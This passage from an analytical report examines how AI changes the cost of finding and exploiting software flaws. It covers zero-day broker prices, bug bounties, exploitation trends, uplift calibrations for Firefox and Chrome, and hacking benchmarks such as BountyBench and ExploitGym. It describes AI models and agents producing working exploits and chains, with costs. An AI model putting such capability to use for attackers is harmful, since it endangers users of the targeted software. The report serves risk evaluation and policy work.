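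d'Antoine and Vlcek agree that a flaw which anyone's AI can find is worth little. They disagree about the best-defended products. d'Antoine expects AI to search these hardest, so that even expensive exploits become half-days, while Vlcek expects each better model to expose a new set of difficult flaws that only a few people can find.

The answer depends on how often people searching independently find the same flaw. Ellis cites RAND's estimate that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a secret stockpile each year, but that estimate is from before AI could do much of the searching. Vlcek reports that when AISLE ran different analysis tools on the same code, their findings barely overlapped. This supports his case less than it seems to, because if each search has only a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, two searches will rarely both find it, but there is a 64% chance that at least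 one of 20 independent teams will. One report to the maker is enough to end the secret.

### Offers and sales since 2025

Hardly any public prices are recent enough to test these arguments. Zerodium withdrew its list in January 2025, and Crowdfense's doesn't seem to have changed since 2024. Advanced Security Solutions made its $20 million offer in August 2025, eight months before Mythos Preview. Crowdfense may have changed what it pays without updating its list, so the old list is not evidence that AI has had no effect.

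Exploits that stopped working sooner may have hurt brokers even before these models appeared. The news site ForkLog attributes Zerodium's decline partly to richer competitors and partly to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the time an exploit stayed useful and increased brokers' risks.

There is no known public record of what anyone paid for a secret exploit in 2026. The most recent documented price is the $500,000 that Operation Zero agreed to pay Peter Williams in June 2025. Calif combined five Chrome flaws into its own exploit before XBOW finished its August chain. It earned $117,000 for the work in 2026, but the money came from rewards rather than from a buyer who wanted to keep the flaws secret.

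In November 2026, the podcast network Security Conversations published an interview with Bruce Dang of Calif. The interview's notes mention a "$50 million iPhone exploit chain" that Calif refuses to sell. That figure is two and a half times the highest known broker offer, $20 million, but it is neither an offer nor a sale price. Because Calif won't sell the chain, it doesn't have to find out whether anyone would pay that much.

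### What exploit developers expect

Mark Dowd, who co-founded Azimuth and now runs the exploit firm Vigilant Labs, discussed AI's effect on prices in April 2026. According to the summary of Security Conversations' *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (2026), he explained why an AI "Mark Dowd in a box" was less of a threat than the hype suggested. The conversation also covered a possible split between high-end and low-end vendors and the pricing of full chains, but the summary gives no prices.

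Ellis, drawing on this interview and Dowd's earlier talks, expects the market to divide. At the top, a few firms would sell exploit chains to governments for millions of dollars. At the bottom, many police forces would buy simple push-button tools that unlock phones. There would be less business in between. Ellis thinks AI helps experts more than beginners when the target is well defended. His evidence is a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 54 of 63 planted bugs, plus 18 real ones that were previously unknown. Teams of elite security researchers had built all three winning systems.

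In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli and colleagues similarly expect unverified bug reports to become cheaper and well-documented ones to command a premium. They expect reliable exploit chains to remain a separate product whose price doesn't collapse.

Exploit developers know prices that outsiders don't, so their expectations deserve some weight. But firms like Dowd's would lose business if customers decided that AI could replace them. The timing also matters, because Dowd's interview and Ellis's analysis both appeared on 24 April, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about four months before XBOW completed its Chrome chain. XBOW's success still fits the claim about experts, since an experienced researcher directed the AI, but it fits less well with the idea that only a few specialised firms will continue to build full chains.

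### What happened to bug bounties

Bug bounties have changed more visibly than brokers' prices. In 2025, Apple raised its published reward for a full exploit chain to $2 million, according to Ellis. That is 29 to 40% of what Crowdfense offers for an iPhone exploit, and a researcher who accepts it doesn't have to deal with a broker or worry about how the exploit will be used. Apple raised the reward before the 2026 models came out, so the increase can't be a response to their capabilities.

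Google paid researchers more than $17 million in 2025, a record and over 40% more than in 2024. This doesn't show that a typical flaw became more expensive, because the total also rises when researchers report more flaws or more serious ones. In 2026, Google changed its rewards and bonuses for Android and Chrome to favour the kinds of report it found most useful. Pesoli and colleagues see this as a response to AI. They expect programmes to pay less for suspected bugs and more for reports that include a reliable demonstration, an analysis of affected versions and a suggested patch.

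Other programmes shut down or became harder to enter. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites the end of the bounty for curl, a widely used data-transfer program, and a March 2026 policy change at the bounty platform Bugcrowd to deal with "AI-slop submissions". HackerOne introduced a requirement based on the quality of a researcher's past reports. The podcast Three Buddy Problem also listed pauses at the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, and at Node.js, a system for running web applications. Node.js had lost its funding.

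A bug bounty programme can become too expensive even if flaws are no easier to find. Suppose it pays $1,000 for each valid report and spends $100 checking every report. If one report in five is valid, each valid one costs $1,500. If AI floods the programme with invalid reports and only one in 50 is valid, the cost rises to $6,000. The maker might then lower the reward or close the programme, and an outsider could mistake this for evidence that flaws had become cheaper.

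These changes also weaken Schechter's method of measuring security. An unclaimed reward can set a lower limit on the cost of breaking a product only if anyone who finds a flaw is eligible for the reward. Once a programme turns away newcomers, some people who could break the product cheaply may be unable to claim it.

### More attacks, but mostly on known flaws

If AI had made zero-days cheap for every attacker, one might expect a surge of attacks that use them. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) examines this, and Greig (2026) gives the main figures in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Public disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws Google tracked in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly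 rate rose by about two-thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports growth of almost 100%, possibly because that figure compares different periods.

Google's analysts attributed the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They thought attackers might find it easier to have AI study patches and public demonstrations than to search for unknown flaws. In one case, an AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within the week.

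Geenens presents figures that seem to contradict Google's. In July 2026, a project called the Zero Day Clock put the average time from disclosure to the first known attack at minus eight hours, down from 21.5 days in 2025. More than 80% of the exploits it tracked were zero-days. A few flaws that attackers used long before disclosure can make the average negative, but the 80% figure is harder to reconcile with an increase driven by n-days. The two sources probably count different sets of attacks. Until someone explains the difference, neither is strong evidence about the supply of zero-days.

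AI-discovered flaws are not obviously less dangerous than others. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that half of them allow remote code execution. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers have used few of them, based on research by the security firm VulnCheck. But VulnCheck also found that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of all the vulnerabilities published that year, so 1% may be normal.

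Faster exploitation of known flaws could lower zero-day prices by giving buyers a cheaper alternative. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested such exploitation on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet delivered to users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can repeat this for every release has less reason to buy a Firefox zero-day. Criminals already wanted exploits for known flaws. Trend Micro's *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk* found steady demand for these "n-day" exploits on underground markets from January 2023 to January 2026, including a request for one against a flaw disclosed in 2011.

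### Have defenders made exploits scarcer?

Fixing more flaws makes exploits scarce only if it removes a large share of the usable flaws. If a browser has 1,000 usable flaws and its maker fixes 200, attackers still have 800. If it has 40 and the maker fixes 30, the remaining 10 may be very hard to find. In both cases, some owners of secret exploits will lose them, so the price of new exploits could rise even as existing ones lose value.

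The best data come from Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American firms in the programme with Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from using its models. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms. The number of disclosed flaws found by their own teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

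After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on these firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Part of the decline may be the continuation of an earlier trend. Mosk studied people who report flaws publicly, but if brokers' suppliers reacted in the same way, exploits for the best-defended products would become scarcer and those for neglected products more plentiful.

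So far, attackers don't seem to have run short of flaws to exploit. Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 other large firms outside China and found no significant change in the number of flaws or zero-days that attackers exploited in their products. The firms had only about four zero-days a month between them, too few for the comparison to detect a moderate fall. Before the programme began, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. Many repairs were also still to come, since Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month and had not yet disclosed most of them.

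## Can prices help judge AI's effect on hacking without classified knowledge?

The baseline, or what an attack would cost without AI, is meaningful only for a specific attack, attacker and date. "Hacking an iPhone" is too vague. "Taking full control of an up-to-date iPhone, without the user tapping anything, nine times out of ten" is better, but it still omits the attacker and the date.

How much an attacker must spend depends partly on what they already have. A team that already owns a sandbox escape has to pay only for the rest of the exploit chain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers on a scale from OC1, for amateurs, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Ellis adds that two buyers may get very different value from the same flaw, because some governments spend tens of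 millions of dollars on the staff and systems that turn flaws into intelligence. The price such a government pays is therefore a poor baseline for a criminal gang.

The date of a cost estimate matters because it is getting harder to observe what an exploit would cost to build without AI. Many exploit developers probably use AI now, so the cost of an exploit chain built in December 2026 already includes AI's effect. An assessor can instead use a cost from before the 2026 models, but it may be too low for the current product because software makers have since fixed hundreds of flaws with AI's help.

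### Who knows the baseline?

| Source | What they know | What outsiders don't get |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Their own labour costs, failures and purchases, and how long exploits last in use | Nearly all of it, because agencies keep it secret |
| Researchers who publish | Working time and AI charges for published exploits, and contest results | The cost of hiding an exploit and maintaining it for months, which they rarely have to do |
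| Brokers, vendors and their suppliers | Offers, refusals, sale prices, and how quickly someone fills an offer | Most sale prices, because contracts forbid disclosure |

The agencies are the market's main buyers, so its prices aren't fully independent of what they know. An agency that could build an exploit chain itself for $500,000 has little reason to pay $2 million for one unless it is in a hurry. A published sale price would therefore give outsiders a hint of what the agency knows. But if an agency's estimate and a market price agree, an assessor shouldn't count them as separate confirmations.

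People also move between the three groups. Charlie Miller worked for the NSA before he sold his Linux exploit, and some of the researchers behind RAND's data had worked for governments. D'Antoine says offensive researchers have moved to AI companies. They may know the baseline quite well from their earlier jobs, though old contracts and security clearances could stop them from publishing it.

Research on the exploit market depends on what insiders will say. In late 2025, Roberts and colleagues interviewed security researchers, intermediaries and people from exploit firms, all anonymously. The interviewees said that successful brokers maintain regular relationships with government entities.

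One advantage of market knowledge is that many of its secrets are commercial rather than classified. The parties to a contract can agree to release a price, and a lawsuit can force people to disclose prices under oath, as WhatsApp's did. A former intelligence officer who published a classified cost could go to prison. But if a broker's customer classifies the purchase, the broker's knowledge is no easier to publish than the agency's.

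### Calibrating uplift on Firefox

Firefox is a useful test case because it has both a broker's price and a published AI cost. The uplift factor is:

U = B / A

Here *B* is the cost without AI and *A* is the cost with AI of making the same product.

One possible baseline is the $300,000 that Crowdfense offers for a full Firefox chain. Another is labour. The median exploit in the RAND study took 22 days once the group had found the flaw, so at an assumed $1,500 a day it would cost $33,000. For the AI cost, Anthropic's test with Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits for about $4,000, or $2,000 each. The list price then gives an uplift of 150, and the labour cost gives 16.5:

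$300,000 / $2,000 = 150

$33,000 / $2,000 = 16.5

The two estimates differ about ninefold even though the AI cost is the same in both, and neither is a like-for-like comparison. Crowdfense's price is for a chain that escapes the sandbox and that its customers can use in secret, whereas Opus's exploits worked only with the sandbox removed. The labour baseline is closer, since it is also for a single exploit and a flaw already found, but it is still rough because the 22 days were calendar days. Counting only the roughly 16 working days would lower it to about $24,000.

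Including the search for the flaw raises both the human and AI costs. Developers told RAND that finding a flaw took about a month on average, which adds $45,000 and brings the labour baseline to $78,000. Anthropic didn't publish what its search of Firefox cost. For illustration, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* assumes $5,000 to $20,000 in AI charges for a search of that size, plus $5,600 to $56,000 for checking the 112 reports. With the $4,000 for exploit attempts, the whole campaign would have cost $14,600 to $80,000, or $7,300 to $40,000 for each of the two exploits it yielded. The uplift then falls to between 2 and 11. An attacker might have spent less per exploit by stopping the search at the first promising flaw.

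The AI figure includes failed attempts, but the labour figure doesn't. If a human team abandons half its projects after doing all the work, each successful exploit costs it $156,000. That doubles the uplift, to between 4 and 21.

Finishing work, by contrast, lowers the measured uplift. Suppose an expert needs 60 more days, or $90,000, to add a sandbox escape to Opus's crude exploit and make it reliable enough to sell. The finished chain would cost $97,300 to $130,000, so the uplift measured from the list price would drop from 150 to about 2 or 3. A better model wouldn't help much if the expert still had to do all the finishing, because the $90,000 would limit the uplift to 3.3 even if the AI were free.

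| Comparison | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price, against exploit attempts only | $300,000 | $2,000 | 150 |
| 22 days of labour, against exploit attempts only | $33,000 | $2,000 | 16.5 |
| Labour including search, against AI including search and checking | $78,000 | $7,300–$40,000 | 2–11 |
| The same, if half of human projects fail | $156,000 | $7,300–$40,000 | 4–21 |
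| List price, against AI including search, checking and 60 days of finishing | $300,000 | $97,300–$130,000 | 2.3–3.1 |

The 60 days are an assumption, and newer models do more of the finishing themselves. XBOW's $45,000 chain against Chrome did escape the sandbox. Crowdfense's $1.5 million price for a desktop Chrome chain implies an uplift of 33, while XBOW's estimate of the labour it saved implies 9 to 14. The two baselines differ by a factor of about three here, probably in part because the AI-assisted product is closer to the one on the price list. Counting XBOW's months of preparation would lower both estimates.

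Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, expects the number of exploits an organisation can produce to depend mainly on how many tokens it can pay for. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge. This requires an AI agent that can search for a solution without human help. For attacks where that is possible, the cost of the finishing work is part of the AI bill, so an assessor can measure it instead of guessing.

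### What developers and evaluators measure instead

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the concern as AI lowering barriers for people who want to exploit known flaws or discover new ones. Exploit prices would be one way to measure those barriers, but there is no public sign that any AI company or government evaluator has set a threshold based on them.

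Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice as if-then rules, in which a certain test result triggers a safeguard. The thresholds refer to what a model can do. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for instance, doesn't depend on what a model's exploits would sell for. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic's greatest worry about Mythos Preview was that it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those blocks into a complete attack. Its skill at developing exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted its release.

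Task success is a popular measure partly because a computer can check most of it. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a model must submit a secret value that proves it ran unauthorised code. Another AI model then reads the record of the attempt and rejects the attempt if the exploit used an easier flaw than the intended one. Evaluators can also switch individual defences on and off to measure how much each one hinders the model, which is very hard to work out from prices.

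Some evaluators also publish costs. In November 2026, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching bugs, ranked Meta's model Wonder first with 80.36%, at $3.66 per test. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98% at $1.34 per test. Each success therefore cost about $4.55 with Wonder and $1.72 with GPT-6 Sol. Without the cost of human work on the same tasks, though, these figures can't show uplift.

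Expert hours can measure how much work an exploit takes a human, and they don't depend on how badly anyone wants the exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute used them for its simulated network attack. Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, records how long the fastest human team took on each. Murray and colleagues use this time as a measure of difficulty, but note that a tedious puzzle can take a long time without being hard.

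They also considered using the size of a bug bounty to measure difficulty, but found that the two didn't always match. Instead, they had an AI model rank the tasks in four different ways, combined the rankings, and asked a human expert to check some of the results. Their no-AI baseline came from incident data and expert review, and most of the data was from before attackers used AI widely.

Unlike hours of work, prices reflect scarcity. If only 20 people in the world can build a certain exploit and none will work for a criminal gang, it doesn't help the gang that the job takes just 100 hours. An AI model that could do the same work would save few hours but remove the gang's main obstacle.

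### Valuing AI agents by bug bounties

*BountyBench* (2025) measures AI hacking partly in dollars. It recreates 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws that had earned researchers bounties of $10 to $30,485. AI agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a flaw without being told about it, exploiting a flaw given its full report, and patching it.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model o3, was the best at finding flaws. It found five of the 40, and those five had earned $3,720 in bounties. The best patching agents fixed 36, worth up to $14,422. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at exploiting flaws, succeeding on 67.5% of them. Exploiting flaws is the task most similar to what brokers sell, but *BountyBench* puts no dollar value on it because the harm from an attack is harder to quantify.

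The dollar totals, $9,700 for finding flaws and $69,508 for patching them, can mislead because they add together the results of eight agents. If several agents patched the same flaw, its bounty counts several times. The largest bounty also strongly affects the totals. One agent patched 90% of the flaws (36) but earned only $14,422, less than a third of the available money, so it must have missed the flaw worth $30,485.

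Codex's search cost $123 in AI charges, apparently for all 40 flaws together. If so, it found $30 worth of bounties for every dollar spent. If the charge was $123 per flaw, the search cost $4,920 and lost money. Neither figure includes the human work of setting up the systems and tasks, which took up to tens of hours each.

The benchmark also gives some idea of how much of the difficulty lies in searching for flaws. When the agents received a hint about the general type of weakness, the value of the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

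Later systems scored higher. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) used separate AI agents for tasks such as planning an attack and evaluating the result. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the system exploited 65% of the flaws and found 20%, while a general-purpose coding agent using the same model exploited 45% and found 5%. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about one in seven of the flaws the system reported matched a flaw in the benchmark, so users would have had many reports to check.

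He and colleagues published success rates but no dollar values. Their best system found eight flaws and Codex found five, but those eight could be worth less than $3,720 or more than $30,000, depending on which flaws they were. The results are from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so current models would probably do considerably better.

*BountyBench* can't be used to check brokers' prices, because its flaws are a different kind of product from the exploits brokers buy. *ExploitBench* (2026) describes the web flaws in *BountyBench* as much simpler than flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. An attack on a website typically works in one step, whereas an engine exploit must gain control of the program's memory in stages. Even the largest bounty in *BountyBench* is well below the $50,000 that Crowdfense offers for an exploit against a home router.

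### Old lists, inflated offers and stolen passwords

The best-known price lists are out of date, which makes them a poor guide to the current market but may make them more useful as a baseline for measuring AI's effect. Crowdfense set its prices in 2024, so they can't include the effect of the 2026 models. To match the dates, an assessor could test a new model on the 2024 version of a product on the list. However, many flaws in that version are now public, and the model may have learned about them in training.

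Brokers can also advertise prices that they never pay. If a broker exaggerates all its prices by the same proportion, the ratios between them stay correct, but different brokers' ratios disagree. Trend Micro reports that Zerodium and Crowdfense both advertised $1 million for a zero-click Windows attack, but that Zerodium advertised $500,000 for a Chrome chain and Crowdfense advertised $1.5 million. Chrome may have become harder to exploit between the dates of the two price lists, but an outsider can't tell how much of the threefold difference this explains.

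Contest prizes are a better check because the organisers actually pay them. At Pwn2Own Vancouver in 2024, prizes for full browser chains ranged from $85,000 to $200,000, according to Trend Micro. These fall between the two Firefox baselines of $33,000 and $300,000. Dividing them by the same $2,000 AI cost implies an uplift of 43 to 100. However, this comparison has the same problem as the one using the list price, because Opus didn't produce a full chain.

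Since no single baseline is reliable, an assessor should give a range and check whether it is narrow enough for the decision. If a government wants extra safeguards for any model that makes an attack at least five times cheaper, a range of 9 to 33 would settle the matter. A range of 2 to 11 would leave it open because the true figure could be on either side of five, and averaging the two ends wouldn't resolve that.

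Exploit prices also don't measure attacks that need no exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, misusing login details in 22% and phishing in 16%. Among the cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated, exploits accounted for 33%, stolen login details for 16% and phishing e-mails for 14%. If AI made phishing far more effective, exploit prices might fall even though exploits were no easier to make.

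Better price data wouldn't fix this. Murray and colleagues model nine types of attack separately, and exploit prices are irrelevant to some of them, such as phishing and break-ins with purchased passwords.

Manipulation would become a bigger problem if prices started to guide policy. For example, a rule might restrict any model with an uplift of ten or more. A model with an AI cost of $45,000 would meet that threshold if the baseline price was at least $450,000. The model's developer would want to cite a low price, while a firm selling protection against AI attacks would want to cite a high one. A broker could affect whether the model was restricted by changing the prices on its website, without buying any exploits.

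Counting only completed sales would make manipulation more expensive, because somebody would have to pay the reported price. But so few sales become public that two friendly firms could still distort the average with one inflated deal. Using prices as one piece of evidence would be safer than letting them trigger a restriction automatically.

### How to get better data

The easiest improvement would be for AI companies to report their costs in more detail. Pesoli and colleagues recommend reporting the number of runs, the cost of failed runs, the hours spent checking results, the engineering work on supporting software, and the time until the first useful finding. These figures would have replaced several assumptions in the Firefox calibration, and companies could publish them without revealing how any exploit works. The published figures would still be biased towards successful searches,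 because organisations are much less likely to announce a search that found little.

Better data on sales would be harder to get. Roberts and colleagues propose that brokers and resellers disclose their suppliers, investors and subcontractors when they bid for government contracts. They also want fuller company registries and a voluntary certificate that would give responsible brokers faster export licensing. These proposals would show who sells to whom, but none includes disclosing sale prices.

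Governments could add prices to such a scheme. Certified brokers might confidentially report each sale to a statistical office, including the product, the date, the terms and whether the sale was exclusive. The office would publish averages only for categories with enough sales to protect the participants. If it reported that three iPhone chains had sold for an average of $4 million, a broker that sold two of them for $3 million each could work out that the third had sold for $6 million. There may never be enough sales of the most expensive chains to publish an average safely.

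Operation Zero wouldn't take part, and agencies might object that the averages would reveal what they were buying. Publishing the figures after a two-year delay would reduce that risk. The delay would have little effect on the baseline, since the most useful sales were made before 2026.

A panel of former brokers would be quicker to organise. It could follow the Delphi study by Murray and colleagues, in which nine cybersecurity experts made separate estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of AI's effect also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. Prices, like the number of attackers, have no upper limit, so a panel would probably give a wide range for a zero-click phone chain.

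The organisers could ask what a precisely defined exploit chain would have sold for in December 2024, and how many hours it would have taken to build. Former brokers might still be bound by confidentiality agreements, but a price range for a type of product would reveal less than the price of a particular deal. Some brokers' knowledge would also be out of date, and some would have money invested in exploit firms. The organisers could compare the estimates with prices that later emerge in court to find out whose deserve the most weight.

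A government institute could also measure the baseline directly by hiring two similar teams to attack the same product and letting only one of them use AI. If a Chrome chain takes six to nine months, as XBOW estimates, the team without AI would cost $420,000 to $630,000, less than half of what Crowdfense offers for such a chain. A single pair of teams would give only a rough answer, because researchers' skills vary so much. It may also be hard to find good researchers willing to work without AI for nine months.
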